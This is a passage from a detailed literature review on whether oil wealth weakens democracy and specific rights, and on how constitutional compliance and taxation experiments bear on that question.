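Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte argued that conflict and poor institutions make a country dependent on resources, because other industries don't grow there. They found that resource abundance went with better institutions and faster growth, the opposite of what the resource curse implies. *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a blog post from NYU DRI, a research institute at New York University, summarizes their results.

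Their argument is a serious problem for studies like Ross's first one, which measured dependence and so may have picked up the effects of poverty. Ross got similar results in 2009 when he repeated his analysis with oil income per person, so the choice of measure cannot fully explain his findings. Politics also has some effect on oil income per person, but Ross argues that companies explore less under bad governments, which should make a curse harder to detect.

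Some researchers have looked for a measure of oil wealth that governments could not influence. Cassidy (2019) predicted oil production in 172 countries from the location of geological basins, which formed long before states existed. He compared these predictions with democracy between 1966 and 2008 and found that oil production impeded it. Tsui (2011) used the timing and size of oil discoveries and found that a discovery of 100 billion barrels damaged a country's democratic prospects for three decades.

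Using geology to measure oil wealth addresses the objection that bad rulers pump more oil. But the countries above the largest deposits may still have something else in common, and many of them are around the Persian Gulf.

### The Arabian Peninsula

Ross allowed for this problem in 2001 by giving the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula a baseline of their own. They scored 3.7 points lower than his other variables could explain. With this baseline, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 percent but was still statistically significant. The peninsula is also prominent in the later work. By Andersen and Ross's count, six of the eleven countries that produced more than $500 of oil per person in 1970 are there: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

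Smith and Waldner go further and argue that any curse is almost entirely confined to these monarchies. Their main reason is survivorship bias. A dataset of countries includes only the territories that became countries. A tiny emirate with oil had a good chance of surviving as an independent state, while a similar one without oil was more likely to become part of a larger neighbor and so never appear in the data. Researchers then see several small monarchies with oil and hardly any without it, and may conclude that oil preserves monarchy when it actually helped these states stay independent. When Smith and Waldner correct for this bias, they no longer find evidence of a curse.

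Outside the region, the record is mixed. Most Latin American producers have become democratic since the early 1980s. African producers made some progress and then stalled, and Southeast Asia has both new democracies and durable dictatorships. Smith and Waldner think oil may have helped some new democracies last. Thad Dunning has proposed that oil might help democracy in Latin America because incomes there are very unequal. The rich fear that voters would take their property, and they have less to fear if the government can fund itself from oil. Like the rentier theory, his argument starts from a government that doesn't need taxes, but it concludes that this makes the rich more willing to accept democracy.

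Ross points out that no authoritarian country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became democratic between 1960 and 2008. The countries that failed to do so include Russia, Angola, Gabon, Malaysia and the Gulf monarchies.

The two sides might also interpret an oil curse confined to the Gulf differently. The Gulf monarchies depend more completely on rents than any other states. If rents free a ruler from his subjects only when they make up nearly all his income, the effect should appear mainly in the Gulf, and a curse confined to that region would support the theory. Ross's 2001 estimates count against this reading, since in them the first barrels of oil did the most harm to democracy. If the monarchies owe their survival to their ruling families or to British protection, a curse confined to the Gulf would not support the theory. Regressions are unlikely to separate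 these explanations with so few cases, all in one region.

### Rule of law as the deciding condition

Several researchers now think that the effect depends on the institutions a country already has. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) tested this on 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014 in *New evidence on the oil-democracy nexus utilising the Varieties of Democracy data*. They used data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which experts rate many aspects of each country's politics, and which has separate scores for five kinds of democracy, including electoral and liberal democracy. They measured both abundance and dependence, using the value of oil and gas as a share of GDP to measure dependence.

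Across all 100 countries, more oil went with less democracy, but the effect of abundance was very small. They estimated that doubling oil value per person would lower a country's electoral democracy score by about 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the following five years. When they divided the producers into large and small, most of the effects were no longer significant, and they concluded that the curse "vanishes". That conclusion is too strong for the small producers. The coefficient for electoral democracy in that group was −0.003, almost the same as the −0.004 for all countries, but it was much less certain because the group had only 32 countries.

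In the Middle East and North Africa, dependence harmed all five kinds of democracy, while abundance had no significant effect. This fits the idea that a ruler's need for other income matters more than his wealth, although the sample was only 14 countries.

Their main result was that more oil went with less electoral democracy where the rule of law was weak, and with more where it was strong. For abundance, the turning point was a rule-of-law score of about 0.57 in the full sample and 0.62 in the Middle East and North Africa, on a scale from 0 to 1. For dependence, it was about 0.32 and 0.49. On this account, a country above the turning point could find oil without losing its democracy.

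The direction of the result is plausible, but I wouldn't rely on the thresholds. In the full sample, the published coefficients for abundance imply a turning point of 0.75, not 0.57, and the discrepancy is too large to come from rounding. The method also uses past values of the variables to deal with reverse causation. In most of the regressions, the standard test of whether those past values are suitable gives a result at or very near 1, which usually means there are too many of them for the test to detect a problem.

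It is also hard to treat the rule of law as a condition that came before the oil, because Bergougui and Murshed measured it in the previous five-year period, when many of these countries had already been exporting oil for decades. If oil had already weakened the courts, a weak rule of law would be part of the harm and not an independent cause of it.

### The nationalizations as an experiment

The nationalizations are the closest thing in this literature to a natural experiment on rulers who stop needing their subjects' money. Foreign companies were already pumping the oil, and within about a decade much of the income shifted from them to governments. But the governments chose to take it, and a leader willing to seize the property of Western companies may also have been unwilling to share power at home, in which case his character could explain both the nationalization and the lasting dictatorship.

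The cross-country evidence comes mainly from autocracies. Findings on democracies are mixed, according to Ross. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no benefit, and a few find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and undermines poor ones. The evidence that oil keeps people from gaining political rights is much stronger than the evidence that it takes rights away from people who have them.

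Nearly all these studies measure regime type, not whether governments comply with written rights. Bergougui and Murshed explain that Polity mostly captures formal institutions, Freedom House is closer to rights in practice, and V-Dem is somewhere in between. None of the three scores compares a government's conduct with its own constitution.

Suppose two monarchies have no elections. One country's constitution promises only free schooling and respect for private property, and the king keeps both promises. The other's promises a free press, but the king jails editors. Both countries might get Polity's lowest score, although only the second king is violating his constitution. If the first king began to confiscate his subjects' land, his country's score might not change.

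## Cross-country studies of particular rights under oil wealth

Researchers have separate scores for torture, courts, property and the press, so they can test whether oil weakens some rights more than others. In theory, the rights that help people organize against a ruler should weaken first.

### Torture, killing and arbitrary imprisonment

Human rights scholars group freedom from torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment as personal integrity rights. DeMeritt and Young, in *A political economy of human rights* (2013), argue that a government loses less by violating these rights if it does not get its revenue from its citizens. People who are dead, in prison or in hiding produce nothing to tax. A government that lives on oil therefore has less reason to avoid indiscriminate violence than one that needs their taxes.

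They tested this on data from many countries, using several measures of oil and fuel rents and several measures of violations. In every version, states that relied on oil violated these rights more, by enough to matter. Civil war is a more serious worry than the choice of measure, because governments fighting rebels torture and kill more, and war also raises dependence on oil.

de Soysa and colleagues partly avoid this problem. They measured oil production per person instead of dependence, and they controlled for civil war. They also found more political killing and torture where oil wealth was higher. In their explanation, the elite uses oil money to pay for violence against its opponents. DeMeritt and Young instead stress that the violence costs the government little in lost taxes. A government with plenty of tax revenue could also pay for police, so only DeMeritt and Young's explanation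 depends on where the money comes from. The two sets of results fit both.

Evidence from the Middle East suggests that repression depends on oil income per person as well as on how much a country relies on oil. Cammett, Diwan and Leber (2019), in *Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?*, note that repression is markedly heavier in countries with middling oil income per person, such as Algeria and Iraq, than in the richest Gulf states. In 2014 oil and gas rents were 62 percent of GDP in Iraq and 65 percent in Kuwait, but Kuwait's rents per resident were almost eight times as large. Neither government needed much tax, but Kuwait's could afford to keep far more of its people content.

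### Courts

Cruz (2023), in *The Political Economy of Judicial Independence Under Authoritarianism*, starts from one reason some autocrats allow independent courts, the need for investment. Investors avoid a country whose ruler can seize their property. A ruler who lets judges overrule him reassures them and can then tax the businesses they build. Egypt's government, which had a history of expropriation, loosened its control of the courts to attract foreign investors. Opposition groups soon began using the same courts to challenge government policies, so the protection extended beyond the investors it was meant for. A ruler with oil can get revenue without taking that risk.

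Cruz tested this on about 1,700 observations of autocracies since 1980, each covering one country in one year. His score for judicial independence in practice combines several existing ratings. Comparing each country with its own past, he found that courts were less independent when proven oil reserves were larger. The result held when he multiplied reserves by the world oil price, which most autocrats have little influence over.

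The estimated effect of reserves is small. A hundredfold increase would lower judicial independence by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. He also measured resource dependence as the share of government revenue that comes from resources. If he recorded that share in percentage points, as seems likely, a rise from zero to 80 percent would lower independence by about a third of a standard deviation. But the revenue data cover only 290 observations.

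He also found that where reserves were larger, governments purged judges more often, ignored more court rulings and broke their constitutions more. Their courts had weaker legal guarantees and less power to strike down policies. He reports more court packing too (appointing extra judges for political reasons), but that result is doubtful because the scale may run in the opposite direction from the one he assumed. In the same regression, armed conflict goes with less packing and political competition with more, the reverse of his results for purges.

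Cruz concludes that oil affects courts only in autocracies, because the link was not statistically significant in democracies. But the two estimates, −0.02 and −0.01, are too close to show that oil works differently in the two groups. His score also includes a rating of general limits on executive power, so his results may partly reflect the link between oil and dictatorship.

Smith Bravo's *Constraining the Executive in Petrostates* (2021) tested the difference between regimes more directly, with data on 156 countries from 1960 to 2014. It used a score from 0 to 1 for how far judges constrain the government, which covers whether the government respects the constitution, obeys court orders and leaves judges independent. When a dictatorship's oil income rose by one standard deviation above its own average, the score fell by about 0.025. In democracies it hardly changed. The fall is small compared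 with the gap between the average democracy, which scored 0.77, and the average civilian dictatorship, which scored 0.36. Smith Bravo expected the fall to be largest in civilian dictatorships, but his estimates for civilian, military and royal dictatorships differ by only about 0.002.

In *Natural Resource Dependency and Quality of Government*, Anthonsen, Löfgren and Nilsson (2009) compared oil and gas rents as a share of GDP with a 0-to-6 rating of law and order five years later, using data on 132 countries between 1984 and 2006. By their estimate, a country with rents worth half its GDP would score about 0.27 points lower than a similar country with none. They interpret this cautiously because half of the rating measures whether the public obeys the law. A police state with little crime could therefore score well even if its judges always sided with the government.

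de Soysa and colleagues found that oil also reduced access to a fair trial. With four teams using different measures of oil and of courts and all finding harm, the direction of the effect is more certain here than for any other right, though its size is not.

Foreign companies may not suffer from weak local courts, and Smith Bravo suggests that this is why several oil-rich states agree to settle oil disputes through international arbitration. Investors whose capital the government needs can take these disputes to a judge it does not control, while its citizens have to rely on local courts.

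He also found that oil weakened the legislature's power over the government, but the estimate shrank by more than half and lost statistical significance once he accounted for regime type. He therefore reports no effect on legislatures. That conclusion may be too strong, because if oil weakens legislatures by keeping dictators in power, accounting for regime type removes the effect he was looking for.

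### Property

de Soysa and colleagues used a V-Dem score for how many people in a country can acquire, own, inherit and sell private property. In an ordinary regression that compared countries with their own past between 1960 and 2014, a one-standard-deviation rise in oil wealth lowered the property score by about 5 percent of a standard deviation.

Insecure property rights might themselves make a country rely on oil, so they also used an instrumental variable, something that affects oil wealth but should affect property rights only through oil wealth. Their instrument was oil reserves per person ten years earlier. When they compared property rights with only the part of oil wealth that these reserves predicted, the estimated effect grew to about 29 percent of a standard deviation.

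They argue that the ordinary estimate is too low, partly because of errors in the oil data. But their larger estimate is valid only if past reserves affect property rights solely through oil production, and reserves might also attract foreign support for a ruler or help him borrow. Another instrument, the damage natural disasters did to oil producers in other regions, gave an estimate more than six times as large as the one from reserves. By that estimate, a one-standard-deviation rise in oil wealth would cut the property score by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to believe. The direction of the effect is therefore much more reliable than its size.

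The result held without the Middle East and North Africa, although the effect was smaller, so the Gulf monarchies cannot fully explain it. It also held among countries that earned less than $500 per person from oil. The harm tended to be greater in less democratic and more unequal countries, but it did not disappear in the others.

Cammett and colleagues disagree about the richest oil states. They argue that security for private business follows a U-shape as oil income per person rises, with businesses safest in countries that have little oil or a great deal and least safe in between. In their model, the ruler shares just enough oil money to prevent a revolt:

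*T* = *p* × *O* − *c* × *Y*

*T* is the money he hands out, *O* is oil income, *p* is the chance that a revolt succeeds, *Y* is private income, and *c* is the share of private income that a revolt would destroy.

Suppose oil income is 100, private income is 40, and a revolt has a 50 percent chance of success but would destroy half of private income. To prevent a revolt, the ruler must hand out 50 − 20 = 30. If he protects property and private income grows to 60, people have more to lose but also more money to fight with. If their chance of success rises to 70 percent, he must hand out 70 − 30 = 40, so he would rather keep business weak. In a very rich oil state, people are already rich enough to win, so their chance of success is close to 100 percent and hardly changes. The same growth in private income then lowers his payment from 80 to 70, so he gains from protecting business.

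The model's weak point is its assumption that people in the richest states would almost certainly win a revolt. Gulf rulers can call on foreign troops, as Saudi Arabia did in 1990. The model's result might still be right for another reason, such as that rulers can buy support cheaply when there are few citizens to pay.

Cammett and colleagues compared oil rents per person with World Bank ratings of the rule of law for 2010 to 2014. The Gulf monarchies scored above Algeria, Iraq and Iran, and so did countries with little oil, such as Jordan and Morocco. Similar ratings of the business climate showed the same pattern. But this compares countries at one time, and the groups are not as distinct as their argument requires. Iraq, a "middle" country, had more oil income per resident than Bahrain, and Libya had about as much as Bahrain but far weaker rule of law. The ratings also rely partly on the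 opinions of resident business people. In Qatar, for example, the royal family and often other citizens do not face the same consequences as foreigners.

The two sets of findings agree at the lower end, where more oil goes with less secure property. Both could be right, because de Soysa and colleagues' main method fits a steady relationship and would not show an improvement among a few very rich states.

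The Gulf reforms of the 1990s are hard to fit into the U-shape. When oil revenue fell, Saudi Arabia and its neighbors sped up reforms that favored business and foreign investment. Under the U-shape, rulers whose oil revenue fell toward the middle of the range should have become more hostile to business. Bates and Lien's theory, in which rulers bargain with people who can move their assets, explains the reforms more easily.

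### The press

Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin proposed in 2009 that a dictator without much oil may tolerate a freer press because he needs it to supervise his officials. He cannot watch every tax collector and mayor himself, and newspapers can expose the corrupt or incompetent ones. But newspapers also help people organize against him. A dictator who lives on oil gains less from an efficient administration, so he has less reason to accept that risk. In data on many countries over time, they found less press freedom where there was more oil, especially in autocracies.

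Courts can supervise officials in a similar way. Cruz cites Martin Shapiro, who compares courts to a fire alarm because the ruler learns from citizens' lawsuits which officials are causing trouble. People will sue only if they think they have a chance of winning.

Smith Bravo, by contrast, found that changes in oil income had no significant effect on freedom of expression under any type of regime. His measure covers private political discussion and academic and cultural freedom as well as the press. His estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a small harm, about as large as the one he found for courts.

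de Soysa and colleagues found more harassment of journalists where oil wealth was higher, including libel threats, imprisonment and violence. Oil may therefore lead governments to attack particular journalists without much changing a country's overall score for free expression. But this result comes from the same method that gave much larger estimates for property than an ordinary regression did, so the disagreement with Smith Bravo may be partly about method.

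### Women's rights

In 2008 Ross argued that oil harms women's position by reducing their paid work. An oil boom raises wages and the value of the currency, which makes it harder for textile and clothing factories to export. In many poor countries those factories are the first large employers of women outside farming. Oil also raises men's wages and government benefits, so families have less need for a second income. When fewer women have paid jobs, fewer organize, run for office or have much influence at home. Ross compared Algeria with Morocco and Tunisia, which have far less oil, and found that Algerian women were less likely to have jobs or seats in parliament.

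Ross proposed oil, rather than Islam, as the explanation for women's position in the Middle East, and his critics mostly dispute that claim. Pippa Norris argued that longstanding cultural and religious traditions explain more than oil does. Alice Kang pointed to political institutions, such as quotas that reserve parliamentary seats for women. Matthew Groh and Casey Rothschild argued that Ross's results depended heavily on the concentration of oil states in one region. Anthonsen and colleagues had a similar problem in their work on government, where the Muslim share of the population and location in the Middle East overlapped so much that they refused to interpret either effect separately.

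Ross measured jobs and political office, not legal rights. de Soysa and colleagues come closer to measuring legal rights, with separate scores for women's and men's property rights. They found that oil weakened both, with little difference between the two, so these scores do not clearly show that oil did particular harm to women.

### Which rights weaken

| Right | Effect of more oil | Strength of evidence | Main doubt |
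|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from torture, killing and arbitrary imprisonment | Weaker | Moderate; two teams agree | War may increase both abuse and reliance on oil |
| Independent courts | Weaker, mainly in autocracies | Strongest; four teams agree | The effect may be small |
| Property | Weaker in general, perhaps stronger in the richest states | Moderate | The size depends heavily on the method |
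| Free press | Weaker or unchanged | Mixed | Researchers disagree, and their measures differ |
| Women's work and political office | Weaker | Weak to moderate | Hard to separate from region and culture |

These differences are less certain than the general direction. Most of the scores come from experts, and an expert who thinks badly of a government may mark it down on everything. De Soysa and colleagues report that their scores for property and courts move closely together. But they ran the same regression on each score, so the results can be roughly compared. By their figures, a one-standard-deviation rise in oil wealth lowers the rule of law by about 47 percent of a standard deviation, access to a fair trial by about 40 percent, women's property rights by about 36 percent, and men's by about 28 percent.

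The court findings fit the theory best. Rulers with oil have less need to reassure local investors, and the harm to courts is clearest in autocracies, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model implies. The press findings fit less well, because under the theory press freedom should be among the first rights to weaken. Royal dictatorships may have little free expression left to restrict, since they average 0.27 out of 1 for it, compared with 0.41 for the power of judges. But that explanation doesn't work for civilian dictatorships, which average about 0.37 on both.

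The theory also predicts that a ruler's own supporters will keep their privileges. Smith Bravo's findings seem to contradict this. As oil income rose in civilian and military dictatorships, senior ministers had less experience relative to the leader, which he takes as a sign that the leader can replace his allies more easily. But he measured relative experience by dividing the ministers' average time in office by the leader's. If oil helps a dictator stay in power longer, that ratio will fall even if ministers keep their jobs as long as before.

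## Data on written rights compared with practice

Most of the scores in those studies describe how a government behaves, whatever its constitution promises. To find out whether governments break their own constitutions, researchers have to code both the text of each constitution and what happens in practice, then compare the two.

### Coding the text and the practice

David Law and Mila Versteeg produced the first dataset comparing written rights with practice for *Sham Constitutions* (2013). They recorded which of 15 rights were guaranteed in each of 729 constitutions that 188 countries adopted between 1946 and 2010. The rights include protection from torture, fair trials, freedom of religion, the vote, health, education and gender equality in marriage. They measured practice mainly with CIRI, a human rights dataset that covers 1981 to 2010.

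Each country received up to one point for how well it protected each right in its constitution. Its score was the total divided by the number of rights the constitution promised. A country that guarantees ten rights, fully honors three, half-honors four and ignores the other three earns five points and scores 0.5.

Subtraction can hide a broken guarantee, though it seems more natural than division. In a 2021 study of seven rights in post-socialist countries, Katarzyna Metelska-Szaniawska subtracted each country's total for practice from its total for text. If a government guarantees freedom of religion but suppresses it, and allows free movement without guaranteeing it, the two differences cancel out and the gap is zero. Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt rejected subtraction as a measure of compliance for this reason in *The comparative constitutional compliance database* (2023).

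Practice is harder to code than text, especially for social rights. Law and Versteeg had to decide what literacy rate showed that a government honored a right to education, and what life expectancy showed that it honored a right to health. These measures favor rich oil states, which can build schools and hospitals without accepting any limit on their power. A poor government may fail to build them however seriously it takes its constitution.

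### Sham constitutions

Countries that promise many rights and honor few of them get the lowest scores. In a 2012 I-CONnect blog post about the study, *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"*, Law reported that Sudan had the worst score and Zimbabwe the second worst. Sudan was a substantial oil exporter in the period the data cover, before South Sudan became independent in 2011 and took most of the oilfields. Zimbabwe had no oil. This kind of ranking is a poor guide to oil's effects because, as Law pointed out, countries that promise little don't score too badly, however they behave.

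The average number of rights in a constitution rose from 20 in 1946 to 42 in 2016, according to Summary, Judgment's *Three Trends in Constitutional Rights Protection*, which presents work by Versteeg and Adam Chilton, another legal scholar. Governments' human rights records have also gradually improved.

Chilton and Versteeg (2025) found that new constitutions with many rights were followed by worse protection in practice than new constitutions with fewer. They also found that the public believes adding rights has no downside. The first finding doesn't prove that long lists do harm. A government with a bad record may add rights to improve its reputation, and a country that has just removed a dictator may write a long list while the same police and judges stay in their jobs.

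### Why monarchies promise less

Some authoritarian governments promise hardly any rights in their constitutions. *Constitutional Variation among Strains of Authoritarianism* (Law and Versteeg, 2014) gives the example of the Saudi constitution, which requires the media to "employ courteous language" and conform to state regulation. Closing a newspaper for discourteous language is therefore consistent with the constitution.

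One study compared the constitutions of democracies, monarchies, military regimes and civilian dictatorships between 1981 and 2008. Civilian dictatorships were more likely than monarchies or military regimes to have sham constitutions, which promise rights that people lack in practice. They were less likely to have constitutions that omit or limit those rights. These differences remained after accounting for economic development, region and civil war.

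Their explanation is that kings can appeal to tradition and generals have the army, so both can do without the approval that a list of rights might bring. A civilian dictator needs that approval more, at home and abroad, and no court is likely to make him keep his promises. The risk is that his opponents can rally around a clause he has broken, which is Weingast's point about coordination from the ruler's side. A candid constitution can also help a regime's members settle who holds which powers.

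Oil, like monarchy, may lead rulers to promise fewer rights in their constitutions. A ruler with his own income needs his subjects' approval less, so he has less reason to win them over with promises. On the other hand, Gulf rulers who rely on foreign armies have a reason to look respectable abroad. Oil and monarchy overlap so much in the Gulf that it is hard to tell which explains a modest constitution there. Jordan and Morocco, which have kings but little oil, would make useful comparisons.

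If oil leads rulers to promise fewer rights, it would narrow the gap between written rights and practice without making anyone freer. A small gap in a Gulf monarchy could therefore mean that the ruler keeps his promises or that he made few.

### The compliance database

Gutmann and colleagues' database covers 175 countries from 1900 to 2020 and 14 rules in four groups: property and the rule of law, political rights, civil rights, and basic human rights. Its data on constitutional text come from the Comparative Constitutions Project, in which two people code each constitution independently and a third settles disagreements. Its data on practice come from V-Dem's expert ratings. Where V-Dem has several ratings for one rule, a country must score high enough on all of them. For example, its courts may not discriminate against men, women, the poor or members of other social groups.

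Each rule in the constitution scores 1 if the government honors it and 0 if it doesn't. A rule the constitution doesn't contain scores 0.5, whatever the government does.

In the made-up example below, people in each of three dictatorships enjoy 4 of the 14 rights. The database row uses a plain average, although the real database combines the rules with a statistical method called factor analysis.

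| | Candid monarchy | Civilian dictatorship | Dictatorship with no written rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights in the constitution | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Promised rights honored | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Other rights honored | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Law and Versteeg's score (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.33 | No score |
| Compliance database (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Subtraction (lower is better) | −0.07 | 0.57 | −0.29 |

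The civilian dictatorship does worst on every measure, although its people have as many written rights as the others. The dictatorship with no written rights has no score under Law and Versteeg's method, because calculating one would mean dividing by zero. A ruler can also raise his database score on a rule from 0 to 0.5 by deleting a written promise he has been breaking.

Compliance with written rights has risen over the long run, mostly around 1990, and the Americas improved the most. Democracies comply more than other regimes, and military dictatorships comply least. The result for military dictatorships is surprising because Law and Versteeg found that generals are more candid than civilian dictators. However, the two studies cover different periods, and military rulers may promise few rights but still violate most of those they promise.

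Gutmann and colleagues also found more compliance where the constitution allows the dismissal of a head of state or government who violates it. Hereditary monarchs are unlikely to agree to such a clause, and countries that adopt one may already have had rulers willing to accept limits, so the clause may have less effect than the correlation suggests.

Metelska-Szaniawska, Lewczuk and Mętrak (2025), in *Economic consequences of respecting and violating constitutions revisited*, used the database to look for lasting improvements in compliance. They counted a transition into compliance when a country's score rose by more than one standard deviation of its own 1960–2020 scores and the rise lasted at least five years. They found 117 transitions in overall compliance, 12 of them in the Middle East and North Africa, about as many as expected for a region with roughly 20 of the 180 countries in the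 sample. But the region had only 4 of the 111 transitions for civil rights, such as free speech and free media, and 5 of the 120 for basic human rights. The region includes oil-rich and oil-poor countries, so these figures can't separate the effect of oil from the effects of other things its governments share.

They then estimated that income per person was about 9 percent higher 10 to 14 years after a transition in overall compliance than it would otherwise have been. Better compliance on basic human rights and on property was also associated with higher income for some years, but better compliance on political and civil rights had no significant effect.

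These estimates bear on a ruler's reasons to keep his promises. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assumed that a free press and free assembly make people more productive, so a ruler who suppresses them loses tax revenue. If the new estimates are right, the loss may be too small to deter even a ruler who depends on taxes, and oil would make less difference to these rights than their model implies. But the paper is a draft, and its estimates for political and civil rights are imprecise. One of its checks is also unreliable, because the results with controls for regime, democracy and population match the results without them to the last decimal place, which suggests that someone pasted the same numbers into both tables.

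An earlier study by Lewczuk and Metelska-Szaniawska, which the draft extends, found that broken constitutional promises were associated with lower income mainly in poorer democracies and richer autocracies, and that the harm came largely through reduced investment. Several oil states are rich autocracies, but their rulers can bear this cost more easily than other autocrats because losing investment outside the oil industry hardly reduces their revenue.

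### Governments that do more than they promised

Governments sometimes protect rights that their constitutions don't mention. Australia, for example, has no national bill of rights but a good record on most rights. Law and Versteeg call this overperformance and score it separately. Metelska-Szaniawska and Lewczuk studied its causes in 2022. The compliance database deliberately excludes overperformance.

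Rentier states often provide more than their constitutions promise, if welfare is included. The substantial Saudi benefits that Okruhlik described began before King Fahd issued a constitutional text in 1992, so no constitution required them at the time. The government could have withdrawn them when oil prices fell without breaking a constitutional promise, even though people had come to see them as a right.

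Australia overperforms because its voters can remove a government that starts locking people up without trial, and independent judges can order the prisoners' release. Saudi subjects in the 1980s had neither protection, and their benefits lasted as long as the king had the money and thought it wise to keep paying.

### Rights that organizations defend

In *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, Chilton and Versteeg find that written rights people exercise through organizations, such as the rights to form unions and parties and to practice a religion, are associated with better protection in practice. Written rights people hold as individuals, such as free speech and freedom from torture, generally aren't.

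Their explanation is about who will defend the right. A union has members, money, lawyers and a strong interest in its own survival, so when a government attacks it, it can go to court or call a strike. Someone tortured by the police may have none of these, and most people who might be tortured one day don't know they share an interest. Organizations help solve the coordination problem among citizens that Weingast described, but they can only slow down a determined government.

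*Empirical Constitutional Studies*, a review, praises the book and also lists the difficulties of such research, including counting violations and isolating cause and effect. Strong unions, for example, may explain both why a country writes union rights into its constitution and why it respects them. Chilton and Versteeg tried to address this problem in a 2016 article by matching countries that had a right with similar countries that didn't. Metelska-Szaniawska and colleagues object that such matching ignores the order of events, which makes the estimates worse.

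The finding may not carry over to countries where the state bans the organizations that would defend a right. Saudi Arabia allows no political parties, so nobody can defend a right to form them, and its Basic Law doesn't include one. Evidence from such countries therefore can't show whether a written guarantee would help.

State funding can weaken rights less visibly. If a government pays the salaries of clergy or union officials, the written guarantee and the organization may both exist, but its leaders have good reason not to use either. Rulers with oil money can afford to do this on a large scale. The money doesn't always buy loyalty, though. The Saudi royal family paid for religious universities that produced some of its critics.

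An organization's power also depends on what its members can withhold. When teachers strike in an oil state, the government loses no revenue, but when oil workers strike, it may lose most of it. A religious body can refuse its blessing however the government is funded, as the senior Saudi clergy could have done in 1990. If this is right, written guarantees for religious bodies and oil unions should be better respected in rentier states than guarantees for parties and other unions. This prediction would be useful to test because Chilton and Versteeg's results are averages over all kinds of economies.

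### The missing test

A search found no study that puts resource rents and the compliance database in one model, though one may exist. We therefore know of no direct test of whether oil income makes governments break specific promises in their constitutions.

Cruz came closest to comparing written rights with practice when he found that autocracies with larger oil reserves broke their constitutions more. His result appears to rest on a general rating of rulers' conduct, not on a clause-by-clause comparison with what governments did. V-Dem has such a rating, in which experts place countries on a five-point scale from rulers who violate the constitution whenever they want to rulers who never do. Gutmann and colleagues distrust this rating because nobody knows what each expert counts as a violation. The experts even rated Algeria before 1962 and Bahrain before 1971, when neither was independent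 or had a national constitution.

A better test would ask whether a written guarantee makes less difference where the government lives on rents. Each observation would be one right in one country in one year, and the model could be:

*P* = *a* + *b* × *T* + *c* × *D* + *d* × *T* × *D* + controls

*P* is how well the government protects the right in practice, on a scale from 0 to 1. *T* is 1 if the right is in the constitution and 0 if it isn't, and *D* is the share of government revenue that comes from resource rents. A written guarantee changes *P* by *b* + *d* × *D*.

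Suppose *b* is 0.15 and *d* is −0.15. In a country with no rents, protection is 0.15 higher when the right is in the constitution. In a country that gets 80 percent of its revenue from rents, the difference is 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.03, so the written right adds little protection. If *d* is zero, oil may still weaken every right, through *c*, but a written guarantee adds as much protection as it does elsewhere. A study that measured only the gap between text and practice could not distinguish these two cases.

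Most of the data exist. *T* would come from the Comparative Constitutions Project, *P* from V-Dem, and *D* from the revenue figures Prichard and colleagues assembled. The controls should include oil income per person, income from other sources, and civil war. Controlling for oil income per person would let the test distinguish a ruler who doesn't need taxes from one who is simply rich. Each country and each right should have its own baseline. The main version should leave out regime type, since keeping a dictator in power may be one of the ways oil does harm.

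Comparing promised and unpromised rights in the same country would also reduce the bias from experts who rate a government too low on everything, since their ratings would lower both scores equally and leave the difference about the same.

The main source of bias is that rulers choose what to promise. If oil rulers write down only the rights they already intend to honor, written guarantees will seem to work well in oil states, and the test will understate the harm. If they adopt long lists of rights to impress foreign governments, the test will overstate it. The best remedy is to use constitutions adopted before the oil money arrived and see what happened to their guarantees afterwards. The nationalizations of the 1970s are a natural starting point.

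Metelska-Szaniawska and colleagues use a matching method that could help. It compares a country that has undergone a change with countries that had the same history in the years before the change. Fewer countries qualify when the match must cover more years. In their example, only one of three candidates matches over three years, two match over two years, and all three match over one. A study of oil would compare a country whose rents had just jumped with countries that had treated their constitutions in the same way until then.

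Researchers would also have to decide whether an article still counts as a promise while a ruler has suspended it, as Kuwait's emirs have done. The larger difficulty is that a Gulf monarchy whose constitution came after its oil has no period with a constitution before oil to use for comparison. Saudi Arabia, whose Basic Law dates from 1992, would contribute almost nothing. The test would have to rely mostly on producers outside the Arabian Peninsula, where Smith and Waldner think there is hardly any resource curse.

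## Experiments and local studies on taxation and accountability

A ruler who needs taxpayers' money has no reason to bargain with them if they never ask for anything in return. Comparing countries cannot show whether paying tax makes people demand more from their rulers, because countries differ in too many other ways. Some researchers have therefore taxed randomly chosen people and compared them with people they did not tax. Others have compared towns that raise their own taxes with towns funded by oil money or grants.

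### A property tax in Kananga

In 2015 the national government of the Democratic Republic of Congo split the country's provinces into smaller ones. The province governed from Kananga, a city of about one million people, lost its mineral income when the diamond-rich territory of Tshikapa went to another province. The provincial government lost 40 percent of its revenue, according to the finance minister. The governor turned to a property tax that hardly any resident had ever paid, and Weigel (2020) studied the results in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*.

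The government randomly chose 253 of the city's 431 neighborhoods to tax first. In 2016, collectors went door to door there, wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked for the tax. Most owners owed about $2, roughly what the median household earned in a day. Owners in the other neighborhoods were still supposed to pay at the tax ministry themselves, but almost nobody did. Violence later kept interviewers out of one part of the city, so the results come from 356 neighborhoods.

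The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent. Weigel measured political demands by whether people attended a town hall meeting with provincial officials and whether they filled in an anonymous evaluation of the government and took it to a locked box downtown. He could not use voting because the authorities had canceled elections in 2016 and 2017.

In the untaxed neighborhoods, 16 percent of the people in his sample did at least one of these. In the taxed neighborhoods the share was 5 percentage points higher, an increase of 31 percent. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income, counting transport and time. On average, eight months passed between the collectors' work and the measurement, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

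About a third of the comments at the meetings explicitly linked paying taxes to better government. One person complained that the government did nothing about erosion, "so why should we pay?" This is close to the fiscal bargain that Bates and Lien modeled.

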